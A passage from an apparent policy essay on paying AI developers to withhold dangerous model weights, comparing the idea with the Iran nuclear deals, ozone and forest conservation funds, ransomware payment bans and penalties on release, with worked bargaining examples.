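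In early July, missiles damaged three more commercial ships. On July 7 the Treasury cancelled the oil licence, 16 days after issuing it, and OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) gave traders ten days to wind down their business. An American official explained the cancellation by saying that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" (Gokmen, 2026, *US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil*). On July 8 Trump declared the memorandum "over". Del Valle and Dymova, in *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions*, found that both sides were still observing parts of it, and cite a sanctions adviser who thought that cancelling the licence had reduced Washington's leverage.

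On July 10 the Treasury sanctioned a businessman whom it accused of managing assets for Iran's supreme leader. El Ideal Gallego's *Irán acusa a EEUU de "violar" el acuerdo tras las nuevas sanciones* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister replied that this broke paragraph 9, in which the United States had agreed to impose no new sanctions during the talks. Trump then restored the blockade of Iranian ports. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated After Biggest Deal Blows Up in His Face* quotes him as saying that with people like the Iranians "an MOU doesn't mean much".

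The 60 days ran out on August 17, before detailed nuclear talks had begun. That week, the governor of Iran's central bank told state television that the deal had released none of the country's frozen funds, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. His statement matches the American one from June, though the two governments agreed on little else. Siasat's *UAE frees frozen Iranian funds, USD 283M gold to halt attacks* relays a much less certain claim, attributed to Iranian sources, that the United Arab Emirates had sent Iran gold and several billion dollars to stop attacks on Emirati territory. The Emirates had called similar reports in June "false and unfounded". Flight records show that a plane made the trip but not what it carried.

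On August 24 the United States began a new campaign of economic pressure, and the treasury secretary threatened to punish any country that did business with Iran (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Threatens Iran’s Trading Partners in New Economic Pressure Campaign*). By December 2 the Treasury had put sanctions on another 282 people, companies and ships and claimed to have halted Iran's oil trade (Arab News, *US Treasury says moves to isolate Iran’s economy are working*).

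The pressure had not produced a deal. Iran set seven conditions for direct nuclear talks, including an end to sanctions and the release of its frozen assets. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the conditions "absurd", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says 'We've Got Their Money' and Calls Strikes 'Quite Unlikely'*. In the same week of November, Trump argued that the United States didn't need a deal because it already had Iran's money. Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal* reported that later that month he was leaning towards new attacks. On December 1 Qatar was still trying to revive the talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Three days later the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that a senior Iranian official had vowed to keep Hormuz closed until the United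 States met all seven conditions. Okaz also cited a count of 33 Iranian attacks on ships in November.

### Raising the price, or answering a broken promise?

One explanation of Iran's enrichment since 2019 is that Iran learned from the 2015 deal that it could trade limits on its programme for sanctions relief, and expanded the programme to get more. The other is that it stopped keeping its side of the deal after the United States stopped keeping its own. A payer needs to know which is closer to the truth, because providing the agreed relief on time would probably have prevented the escalation if Iran was responding to the American breach, but not if it was seeking more relief.

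The timeline before 2021 fits better with Iran responding to a broken American promise than with Iran trying to win more concessions. A state seeking more concessions had no need to wait for the United States to withdraw, yet Iran kept to the limits while it was receiving sanctions relief and for a year after the relief ended. It then exceeded them gradually and announced each step, which would make sense for a government trying to restore the old deal.

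This explanation accounts less well for how far Iran raised enrichment. Returning to the roughly 20% it had reached before 2015 would have restored its old position, and 60% has very little civilian use. Iran announced the move to 60% in April 2021, days after talks on reviving the deal had opened in Vienna, so it looks like an attempt to improve its bargaining position. The announcement also came days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel, so the move may have been retaliation too. Iran then stayed at 60% for years without reaching 90%. That fits Volpe's account of a state that gains most by stopping short of a weapon, though fear of an attack would also explain it.

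During the 2023 exchange, Iran seems to have adjusted its nuclear programme to what it was receiving. Inspectors found that it had slowed its production of 60% uranium around the middle of that year, while the two governments were arranging the prisoner release. By the end of the year, after Washington had blocked the $6 billion, production had returned to its earlier rate. A single episode can't prove the connection, especially one that overlaps with the start of the war in Gaza.

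In 2026 the order of events is less favourable to Iran. It fired on ships while its licence to sell oil was in force, two weeks before the Treasury cancelled the licence. Iran could answer that the other side had already broken the first paragraph, which ended military operations "including in Lebanon". Davenport reports that Israel's prime minister had declared on June 14 that his country was not bound and that its troops would stay in southern Lebanon. But the ships off Oman had no connection to Lebanon. Iran was most likely defending its new control over the strait, which had given it more leverage than its uranium did.

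A broken promise probably started the escalation, and bargaining probably helped determine how far it went. The terms offered to Iran grew between 2015 and 2026, which fits Bas and Coe's prediction that late deals are more generous. A government tempted to imitate Iran would have to consider what Iran received as well as what it was offered. Between the two deals, Iran endured sanctions, two bombing campaigns and the killing of its supreme leader, and the second deal brought it 16 days of licensed oil sales.

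### The assurance problem

The United States is much stronger than Iran, yet its threats often fail. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, reports separate estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. The usual explanation is that the target thinks the threat is a bluff or believes it can bear the pain. Pauly adds that the target also needs assurance, a believable promise that the punishment will end if it gives in, because a target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to comply.

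Pauly calls this difficulty an "assurance dilemma", because steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of relief less believable. For instance, if Congress passes sanctions that a president cannot easily waive, they will certainly hurt, but the target will doubt that anyone can lift them.

A rough calculation shows how breaking a deal weakens restraint. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 50 a year to Iran, and continuing to enrich uranium is worth 25. Iran has a 90% chance of relief if it complies and a 10% chance if it refuses, since sanctions may erode anyway. Complying raises the chance by 80 percentage points, which is worth 40, so Iran complies. Now suppose the payer has broken an earlier deal, and Iran puts its chance of relief after complying at 40%. Complying then raises the chance by only 30 points, which is worth 15, so Iran refuses.

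The payer could promise more to make up the difference, but it would have to promise more than 83 a year to get the restraint that 50 used to buy. Harsher sanctions may not work either. If they double the value of relief to 100 but lead Iran to see only a 25% chance that they will be lifted, compliance is still worth 15.

This makes the two explanations of Iran's behaviour hard to tell apart from the outside, because someone who doubts the payer and an extortionist will both ask for a larger sum and want some of it in advance. CNA's *Iran says frozen funds key to progress in US talks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an adviser to Iran's supreme leader demanded the release of $24 billion and called it "a test of trust". An American who thought Iran was raising its price would see this as a ransom demand, while an Iranian who remembered 2018 and 2023 would see it as a request for a deposit.

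Pauly gives several reasons a target might expect punishment even after complying, and all of them apply to Iran. First, the coercer may have other demands. American officials cancelled the oil licence because of attacks on ships, so by then Iran would have gained nothing from continued restraint on uranium. Second, other coercers may act on their own, as Israel did in Lebanon and the Europeans did with snapback. Third, the target may fear that complying will reveal something that invites more threats. Iran has refused to let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, and what they found there could guide the next attack.

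To address these fears, he suggests that a coercer tie each punishment to one demand, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. It can also show that it controls the allies who might spoil the deal, and tell the target what it already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. The dial of 2026 went against the first remedy by tying all the relief to Iran's general good behaviour. The 2015 deal came closer, because it covered only the nuclear programme and relied on inspectors to confirm compliance. It collapsed when a new president wanted to bargain over everything else as well.

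Assurance does not have to be perfect, and Pauly notes that targets will accept more risk to escape more severe punishment. Iran signed a deal in 2026, eight years after the United States broke the previous one. But it insisted on oil sales and access to its money before it would discuss uranium.

The same problem would arise if the United States offered a Chinese developer easier access to American chips in exchange for not releasing a model's weights. Officials can revoke an export licence as easily as an oil licence, and might do so over something unrelated, such as a trade dispute. The developer would also lose more by waiting than Iran did. Iran still had its centrifuges a year after the United States left the deal, and could increase enrichment at any time. The value of releasing a model shrinks as rivals catch up, so a developer that waited months for a single payment would have little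 left to gain from a release if the payer defaulted. Monthly payments would limit its loss to one month's decline in that value.

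## Rules on who is paid, for what and at what rate

The payers in the North Korean and Iranian deals negotiated each one separately, so the price depended on how much the other side could frighten them and how long it could hold out. A payer of AI developers could instead decide, before anyone asks for money, who can claim, how much each holder gets and in what form. Some environmental schemes already work this way and have run into many of the same difficulties.

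### Closing the list of claimants

A cut-off date limits payments to holders that already qualified on that date. A developer that builds a dangerous model later can't collect, so the hope of payment gives it no reason to build one. The date has to be in the past, because developers would hurry to qualify before a future one.

The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for giving up gases restricted under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, uses a cut-off date of this kind. Its current work includes hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. Each country measures its cuts against its consumption in baseline years, either 2020 to 2022 or 2024 to 2026. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), the cut-off for factory capacity is January 1 of the first baseline year. A company that built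 a factory during those years might have raised its country's baseline, but the Fund would not pay to convert it.

The cut-off rule fails when a newcomer such as Moonshot would build and publish models for its own reasons, because the rule then only prevents anyone from paying it to stop. One new refrigerator factory adds little to total gas emissions, but one new open model undoes everyone else's restraint. The list of eligible developers also goes out of date quickly, since the leading group can change within a year, while factories run for many years.

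The payer will therefore be tempted to reopen the list, and developers can foresee this. The company in the earlier example, which needed about a 6.7% chance of payment to justify building its model, would build it if it thought an exception was at least that likely.

Even a fund with a firm date can pay the same companies twice. Some factories used Multilateral Fund money to replace an older family of gases with HFCs. They can now claim money to replace the HFCs, on the same terms as a factory that was never paid. The companies did nothing wrong, since the treaty's members restricted HFCs only after the fund had helped to spread them. If a payer first covered hacking risks and later added biological ones, it would face similar claims from developers it had already paid.

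### A price that nobody can bargain up

In Harstad's game, the payer delays because the price is far above the release value, so the holder would rather wait for payment than publish. A low enough price removes the delay. If the release value C is 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, a holder certain of receiving 11 in the next round values that at 9.9 today, so it would rather publish now and get 10. The payer knows this and pays at once. Harstad shows that the same is true of any price between C and C/δ, here between 10 and 11.1.

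| | Negotiated price of 55 | Capped price of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the payer pays in a given round | 2.5% | 100% |
| Games that end in release | 81% | None |
| Payer's expected loss | 55 | 11 |
| Holder's expected payoff | 11.1 | 11 |

The cap costs the holder almost nothing, because the payer so rarely pays at 55. The payer saves because fewer releases happen. The price also no longer depends on E, so a developer earns nothing by making its model better at attacking networks.

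The payer has to convince the holder that the cap is firm, which is difficult. Suppose a holder can take 11 now or wait one round in the hope of 55, with 11 still available if the payer doesn't give in. Waiting is worthwhile if the holder sees more than a 2.8% chance that the payer will give in. A government would need something like a statutory limit to keep the holder's estimate below that.

The falling value of weights helps the payer here. If C, E and the price all shrink by a fifth each round, as in the earlier example, the holder loses more by waiting. The range of prices the payer would pay at once widens to 10 to 13.9, and the holder needs about a 10% chance that the payer will give in to make waiting worthwhile.

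The payer also has to choose whose release value to use. If it pays each holder 10% more than that holder's own C, a developer that raises its C from 10 to 20 raises its payment from 11 to 22. That is a gain of 11, compared with 10 if it published. Paying each holder based on its own C therefore no longer rewards danger, but it still rewards holders for making release more valuable to themselves, by about as much as open-ended bargaining does.

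A single rate for everyone removes most holders' reward for raising their release value, C, but it overpays some holders and may be too low for others. Suppose five developers have release values of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. A rate of 11 is enough for three of them and costs 33, but the other two publish, so the payer gets very little for its money. To satisfy all five, the payer has to offer at least 14 each, or 70 in total, which is 20 more than they give up together. The developer with the highest C then sets everyone's rate and can still gain by raising its C further.

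The Multilateral Fund combines the two approaches by paying the extra costs a company can document, up to a published ceiling. For a chemical producer, eligible costs include the profits lost by closing a plant, which is very close to paying C. They also include the cost of destroying HFC-23, the waste gas that carbon buyers once paid many times as much to have destroyed. For a maker of household refrigerators, the ceiling is $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so a factory that used 100 tonnes could get at most about $1.4 million.

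Companies have little reason to report costs below a ceiling. The fund also raises its ceilings by 32% or 40% for small companies, so UNEP describes rules to stop large ones from qualifying. For makers of refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, officials count all the gas a company uses, not just the gas used on the production line it wants to convert, and they exclude any company partly owned by a multinational. An AI payer would need similar rules to stop a laboratory from claiming through several subsidiaries. It should also pay per developer, not per model, or developers would train extra models to withhold.

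### How baselines grow

Governments that pay for forest conservation also struggle to establish what the recipient would have done without payment. The REDD+ schemes, which pay tropical countries for reducing deforestation, compare actual clearing with a baseline. According to Harstad, Norway's contract with Guyana sets a price of $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and assumes 100 tonnes per hectare. Norway pays this for each hectare by which clearing falls below the baseline, which he describes as estimated and "partly negotiated".

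Each hectare added to the baseline is therefore worth $500 to Guyana, even if the country clears no less forest as a result. If Guyana were going to clear 10,000 hectares and the agreed baseline were 15,000, it would earn $2.5 million without changing its plans. Hoel-Holt and Valseth (2025), in *New financing mechanism for rainforest conservation*, cite several studies indicating that countries have an incentive to overestimate their future deforestation for this reason. A developer can also inflate its baseline, by claiming that it was about to release its model weights.

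One solution is to use a baseline that the recipient can't dispute. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), a fund Brazil launched in November 2025, uses the forest that stood the year before. It would pay countries about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest, whether or not anyone was going to clear it, and deduct $400 or $800 for each hectare lost, depending on how much they clear overall. Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) notes that small increases in clearing could cost a country hundreds of millions of dollars.

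Hoel-Holt and Valseth estimate that clearing a hectare would cost a country between $450 and $850. About $50 of this is the value of future payments on that hectare, and the rest is the deduction. They point out that the deduction works only because the fund pays for all standing forest and so has something to deduct from. At the higher rate, a country that cleared 0.5% of its forest in a year would lose the whole payment. These incentives exceed what small-scale cattle farming earns, but not what large soy or palm oil plantations earn. Hoel-Holt and Valseth acknowledge this limit, although Rainforest Foundation Norway, which commissioned the analysis, wants the Norwegian government to invest in the fund.

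A scheme for AI developers could copy both features. It would pay each eligible developer a fixed monthly sum as long as none of its dangerous models appeared online, whatever the developer had planned. A developer that published one model would lose its payments for withholding all the others. As with soy, the offer would fail if a release was worth more to the developer than everything it would lose.

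A standard baseline still needs a definition of what counts. The forest fund uses fixed criteria, including a minimum tree height of five metres, and excludes plantations. WRI, an environmental research organisation that will give countries technical help with the fund, warns that clearing could move to types of woodland the fund doesn't cover, such as Brazil's Cerrado. It also notes that the current plan counts only damage by fire, so a country could log selectively without losing money. Similarly, a developer could withhold a large model and publish a smaller one trained to fall just below the danger level. Independent testers would have to set that level and measure models against it, because a developer that tested its own models could choose whichever result paid more.

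### The same terms for everyone who joins

If every eligible holder gets the same benefits, threatening to publish earns nothing extra. However, the payer also pays holders that were never going to publish. At a rate of 11 per holder and with a harm of 100, the payments exceed the harm once more than nine holders qualify. If 20 laboratories qualify, the payer would spend 220 to avoid a loss of 100.

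The forest fund shows how much such a scheme can cost. According to WRI, 74 countries with over a billion hectares of forest could take part, and payments would total $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The money is supposed to come from investing $125 billion, of which governments would lend $25 billion. Governments had pledged only $6.7 billion by late November 2025, and Fern's *What is the Tropical Forests Forever Facility (TFFF)?* (2025), updated in February 2026, calls the fund's future uncertain.

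The fund's way of raising money might still suit an AI payer, because payments would not depend on annual votes by donors, as the oil for North Korea did. But the recipients would bear the first losses. The plan assumes that the investments earn 7.6% a year and that lenders receive 4.9%, leaving 2.7% for the forest countries. If earnings fell by a tenth, to about 6.8%, payments to them would fall by 28%. A developer facing such swings might prefer to release its weights.

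Payers can spend less by limiting who may join, but this can exclude the most important holders. To join the forest fund, a country must have a deforestation rate below 0.5%, and to stay in, according to a UN concept note, its rate must not rise. Plant-for-the-Planet's *Mapping the TFFF* calculates that the Democratic Republic of Congo could receive up to $399 million a year but currently qualifies for nothing because its rate is too high. A payer that excluded any developer with a record of publishing powerful models would likewise miss the developers most likely to publish the next one.

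Equal terms also make payment predictable, which removes one protection against moral hazard. Reardon doubts that paying one state tempts others to start nuclear programmes, partly because they could not be confident of similar rewards unless the United States paid far more often than it does. A published rate open to everyone provides that confidence.

The scheme then depends on keeping the reward below the cost of building a model. At a rate of 11, a developer that gives up a release value of 10 gains only 1. But an actor with no release value gains all 11, so it would build any model on which it expected to lose less than 11. Equal benefits therefore also need a cut-off date.

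Recipients may also demand equal treatment, as in nuclear cooperation deals. In testimony to the US Congress, the head of NPEC, a Washington group that studies nuclear proliferation, predicted "tremendous pressure" to give Jordan, Egypt, Turkey and others whatever terms Saudi Arabia obtained. If holders can compare terms, the rest will demand any exception given to one. A payer that gives one developer an extra 5 may have to give nine developers the same, for a total of 45.

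### Benefits that only a compliant holder can use

A developer could spend a cash payment on building its next dangerous model. The payer could instead offer something more restricted, such as help protecting weights from theft, or computing time on the payer's own machines for serving customers. Computing time would suit a Chinese start-up that publishes weights partly because it lacks the chips to serve its users. It would also lose much of its value if the developer published the weights, since other companies could then serve the same model.

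Reardon advises payers to provide only benefits they can reverse if the other side can easily withdraw its cooperation. Hosted computing is easier to reverse than cash or chips, because the payer can switch it off. Switching it off doesn't recover published weights, though, so the benefit still has to be worth more to the developer each month than releasing them.

A payer that restricts its payment to computing time for serving customers can still, in effect, pay for training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them to serve customers. If the payer takes over that work, the developer can use the 6,000 chips to train its next model sooner.

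Benefits in kind can also cost the payer more than they are worth to the holder, and the industries that supply them may press for a deal with weak conditions. The American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed on July 22, 2026, has the kind of domestic backer that Reardon recommends. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the reactor builder Westinghouse would gain work worth tens of billions of dollars over about 30 years. Yet the agreement allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) quotes a Democratic congressman, Brad Sherman, who objected to helping proliferation "just because U.S. companies stand to make a profit".

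### Offers before anything exists

A payer could also try to reach newcomers before they have anything to sell. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that the United States should do this with friendly states that want nuclear power, offering them political, economic and military help in return for forgoing enrichment and reprocessing technology. Washington used to deny them this technology, but France, Russia and eventually China could supply it on easier terms. Punishing an ally for a legal energy programme is also painful and damages other interests.

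Timing is the important part of his proposal. A state with a mature programme, such as Japan or South Korea, has built plants that are expensive to give up, so an offer is unlikely to work. Saudi Arabia and Jordan had no such plants, and he thought they were promising candidates. They should also have accepted a smaller offer, by his account of leverage, than a state that had begun to produce fissile material.

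The model case is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing when it signed its nuclear agreement with the United States in 2009. Taiwan accepted the same restriction, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted it.

Volpe says a high risk of moral hazard is a main difficulty with his own proposal. A payer can't afford to reward every country without an enrichment plant, so it will choose those that seem likely to build one. Countries can then gain by appearing interested. This is even easier for an AI company, which only needs to announce a training plan.

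Buying out newcomers also means paying many that would never have become a problem. Suppose one AI start-up in 20 would eventually build a model worth paying for, and the payer can't tell which. Paying all 20 early is cheaper than waiting only if each receives less than a twentieth of what waiting would cost. If waiting leads to Harstad's bargain, with an expected loss of 55, the limit is 2.75 each. If the payer can hold to a capped price of 11, the limit falls to 0.55. A credible cap therefore removes most of the reason for early offers, though early offers still help a payer that doubts it could hold to the cap.

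The other difficulty is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Volpe expects strong resistance from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, if Washington insists on legally binding promises to give up part of it. Futter and Samuel, in *Accommodating Nutopia*, argue that the treaty banning nuclear weapons could not have been agreed without protecting this right, because many countries that support disarmament refused to ban all nuclear technology. Governments might object in the same way to a promise never to publish AI models, especially where local companies depend on open weights. A payer can soften the objection by asking for restraint for a limited period, but it then has to pay again when the period ends.

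The Saudi agreement is the best recent test of Volpe's idea, and the United States did not get the promise not to enrich. Saudi Arabia was an early-stage candidate and the offer was large, but the agreement omits both the ban on enrichment and a requirement for intrusive international inspections, which the Biden administration's plan had included. Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead, which fits Volpe's argument about rival suppliers. It is less clear whether the Saudis would have refused the restriction whatever they were offered or the Trump administration chose not to insist on it.

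The U.S.-Saudi agreement may also make it harder to persuade other countries to show restraint. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. An administration memo stresses that the United States has no obligation to transfer enrichment technology. The agreement was still before Congress in early December, but AGSI expected it to take effect that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

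### One scheme for three holders

Suppose a payer combines these rules for a class of models that open developers will match in four months. A release today would do $100 million of harm, and the harm from a later release falls evenly to zero over the four months. The release value of an open developer's model starts at $10 million and falls in the same way.

Every holder that joins gets help with security, which is worth 1 to the holder over the period and costs the payer 1.5. Developers that published the weights of a leading model before a past cut-off date also get 10 in cash. The payer spreads the cash and the help evenly over the four months, so both stop if a release makes further restraint pointless.

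| Holder | Value of publishing | Cash | Security help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established open developer | 10 | 10 | 1 | Withholds the model |
| Closed laboratory | −20 | None | 1 | Keeps selling access |
| New entrant with an equal model after two months | 5 | None | 0.5 for the remaining two months | Publishes |

The open developer receives 11, which is within the range the payer would pay at once. At the start of each month, the remaining benefits are worth 10% more to the developer than publishing, so it has no reason to break the deal halfway. The closed laboratory gets no cash because it has no release value to replace, and it can't qualify by publishing something now because the qualifying date has passed. If no entrant appears, the payer spends 13 to avoid 100 of harm. Separate negotiations at equal bargaining power might have cost 55 for the open developer and 40 for the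 closed laboratory, if the payer believed the laboratory's threat.

The scheme's weak point is the entrant, whose help is worth far less than the 5 it can get by publishing. When it publishes, it causes 50 of harm, and the payer has spent 6.5 on the other two for only two months of delay. If there is a one-in-five chance of such an entrant, the scheme avoids 90 of harm on average and costs about 11.7.

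Once the entrant has its model, the payer would gain by breaking its rule and offering 5.5. An entrant that would otherwise have published gains only 0.5 from this, so the exception would attract hardly anyone. But one that has no use for a release and built the model to be paid gains the full 5.5, and others like it may follow. The payer could make exceptions only for entrants with evidence of a commercial plan, such as earlier open models or signed agreements with hosting companies. Some would fake the evidence, but with only 5.5 to gain, they could not spend much on it.

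Two other threats remain. The open developer will have a stronger model in a few months, so the payer has to budget for the next round before this one ends. The closed laboratory can still threaten to publish unless it gets cash. If it carried out the threat, it would lose 20 and the security help, and pay any penalty for release, but the payer would lose 100. The rule against paying it cash therefore works only if the payer is willing to keep refusing.

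## Refusing threats and penalising release

Once a closed laboratory threatens to publish, paying it may look better than refusing. Let q be the chance that the laboratory publishes if the payer refuses. The payer's expected loss is qE if it refuses and the price, P, if it pays. In the earlier example, where E is 100 and the laboratory could negotiate a price of 40, paying is better only if q is above 40%.

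The laboratory can change that by asking for less. If it asks for 5, paying looks better whenever q is above 5%, and few payers could be 95% sure that the threat is a bluff. The smallest demands are the hardest to refuse, and later claimants can make them too, so a payer that judges each case separately may end up paying them all.

A payer can commit to refusing threats by attaching a penalty to giving in. If paying brings the government an extra penalty K, such as fines or resignations, it gives in only when qE is above P + K. If K is 30 and E is 100, a demand of 5 succeeds only if q is above 35%. If E is 1,000, the same demand succeeds whenever q is above 3.5%. A fixed penalty can therefore fail to prevent payment for the most dangerous models, as a vow with no penalty attached does.

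### Laws against paying ransoms

Governments have been trying to remove victims' option to pay ransomware demands, which criminals make after using software to lock or steal data. In January 2025 Britain proposed banning public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents to its consultation supported the ban, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Several asked for exceptions where refusal would have severe consequences, as in hospitals and schools, but such exceptions would give criminals a good reason to attack those institutions.

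Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that the UK's planned ban on ransomware payments was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, and suggested that it had lost momentum. On December 3, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced that the ban would go into a National Security Bill. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), the BBC reported that the ban would also cover threats to publish stolen data, the crime closest to a threat to release model weights, and that organisations that broke it would face fines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable or method of enforcement.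 The announcement also left out an earlier proposal that businesses outside the ban notify the government before paying.

North Carolina was the first American state to forbid its public bodies to pay ransoms, and a state official told The Record that the law takes the decision "off the table". Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms* describes a Pennsylvania bill that would let the governor authorise payments. An attacker would then need to frighten only the governor. Federal officials have considered a national ban with waivers, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*, and waivers would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

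There is little evidence that these bans reduce attacks. Researchers quoted by Government Technology argued that they would not, and an expert quoted by StateScoop thought that criminals might shift their attacks towards organisations that can still pay. Participants in a workshop described by Help Net Security made a similar point about Britain, because British victims probably make up less than 10% of the world's total. Fewer than 30% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, but Britain had no ban yet, so most of the decline must have other causes.

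A ban on paying for AI weights would be easier to get around than North Carolina's ban. A school district can't change state law, but the most likely payer for weights is a national government, which can ask its own legislature for an exception. The ban would still delay payment. If the harm from a release falls at a steady rate to zero over four months and an exception takes two months to pass, the threat loses half its value before anyone can pay.

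The law would also have to allow ordinary compensation, such as paying Moonshot to withhold a model it planned to publish. It could ban all payments for withholding weights except those made under a published scheme, so that officials wouldn't have to decide whether a particular proposal was an offer or a threat. It would need to cover private payers as well as governments.

### A pooled fund and an outside judge

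Several governments would suffer from the same release, so a holder can approach them separately. Suppose a release would cost the United States 50, the European Union 30 and Britain 20, and the holder values release at 10. With equal bargaining power, a single deal with all three costs 55. Separate deals cost 30, 20 and 15, or 65 in total, because each one includes half of the holder's release value, which a single deal includes only once.

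A bigger danger is that one government gives in after the others have refused. If three governments each independently have a 30% chance of giving in, there is a 66% chance that at least one pays. If they put their money into one fund that pays only by unanimous vote, the chance falls below 3%. They would also have to give up the right to pay outside the fund. They would need to contribute in advance, since oil shipments to North Korea often arrived late while their funding depended on annual votes in Congress.

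A unanimous vote would be a poor way to approve routine payments. If each member approves a legitimate payment 90% of the time, more than a quarter of them would be rejected. The fund could pay anyone who meets its published criteria without a vote and require unanimity only for exceptions.

A body separate from the governments could decide who meets the criteria, and it would be harder to frighten into raising the price if it had no power to change the rates. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes something similar for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. The signatories would set up a new organisation at the start, and after a fixed period it would specify the conditions for relaxing the cap.

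Finke warns that companies would work to meet such conditions whatever their purpose. Conditions that are easy to verify also tend to capture the real risk less accurately. Under a payment scheme, a developer could train a model until it was just dangerous enough to qualify. The body could make this harder by publishing its criteria and rates but keeping its test questions secret, though a developer would still know roughly which skills to train. Governments may also dislike handing over the decision. Finke expects countries to be less willing to join an agreement if an expert council could judge the risks differently from them.

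### Making release cost more

Penalties reduce what a holder gains by publishing. A government might fine the holder, exclude it from the domestic market, cut off its chip supply or make it liable for the resulting harm. If the penalty costs the holder F and the holder suffers it with probability s, the release value falls from C to C − sF.

If the release value C is 10, a guaranteed penalty of 8 reduces it to 2. A payer that offers 10% more than the release value would then pay 2.2 instead of 11. If the holder has only a one-in-four chance of being caught and punished, the penalty has to be 32 to have the same effect.

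Penalties do much less when the price is negotiable, because a lower C then makes the payer delay longer, as with the timber boycott. A penalty helps far more if it makes C negative, since holders who aren't seeking payment then have no reason to publish, and threats to publish are less credible. A penalty too small to do this should be combined with a fixed price.

Liability could push C well below zero, but only for developers with enough assets to pay for the harm. A developer that values release at 10 but is liable for the full harm of 100 would lose 90 by publishing. A start-up with assets of 5 can lose only 5, so it still gains from publishing.

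Cutting off chips penalises release only if the developer has access to them and would lose it by publishing. The US already restricts chip sales to Chinese companies whether or not they release weights. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong open model. They may have made release more valuable to DeepSeek, since a shortage of chips is one reason to publish. A promise to sell chips for as long as the weights stay private would give the developer something to lose, if it believed the promise.

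### How the model's strength changes the penalty

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study the reverse kind of rule, which penalises developers for being too closed. The EU does this in effect by exempting open-source models from some of its requirements. In their game, a developer chooses how open to make its model on a scale from 0 to 1, and pays a penalty p if it falls below the regulator's threshold, θ. A second company then adapts the model, which costs less the more open it is, and the two share the revenue. The developer keeps its model closed if

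p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after adaptation, δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the developer's reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of running the model relative to revenue.

If the threshold is 0.5, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and adaptation adds almost nothing, a developer stays closed unless the penalty exceeds 0.67 for a model with a performance of 1, or 3.35 for a model with a performance of 5. The developer of a stronger model gives up more revenue by opening it, so it may treat a modest fine as a business expense. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws from the market.

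In this game, developers tend to keep their strongest models closed even without a penalty, because those models sell well without outside improvements. A penalty on release would therefore change few of their plans, though it would make carrying out a threat more expensive. It would matter more to developers with weaker models, who gain more from openness. The reputational gain from release also grows with performance, so a flat fine that deters a weak developer might not deter a strong one that wants to publish. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties to features such as performance, which makes sense here too.

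The game includes neither competition between developers nor harm from misuse. It also fits Moonshot badly. Moonshot published the weights of one of the strongest open models in the world, and because it is short of chips and eager for attention, it gains from release in ways the game mostly leaves out.

### Where penalties fail

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act against a domestic company. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the order came in an unpublished letter and that Fable 5 returned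 on July 1. The order did not apply to the Chinese companies Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same weeks, or Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July.

Both models that Anthropic switched off ran on its own servers. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that open-weight models have so far avoided American licensing requirements because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. A government that wants to use export controls to prevent a release therefore has to apply them while the weights are still private.

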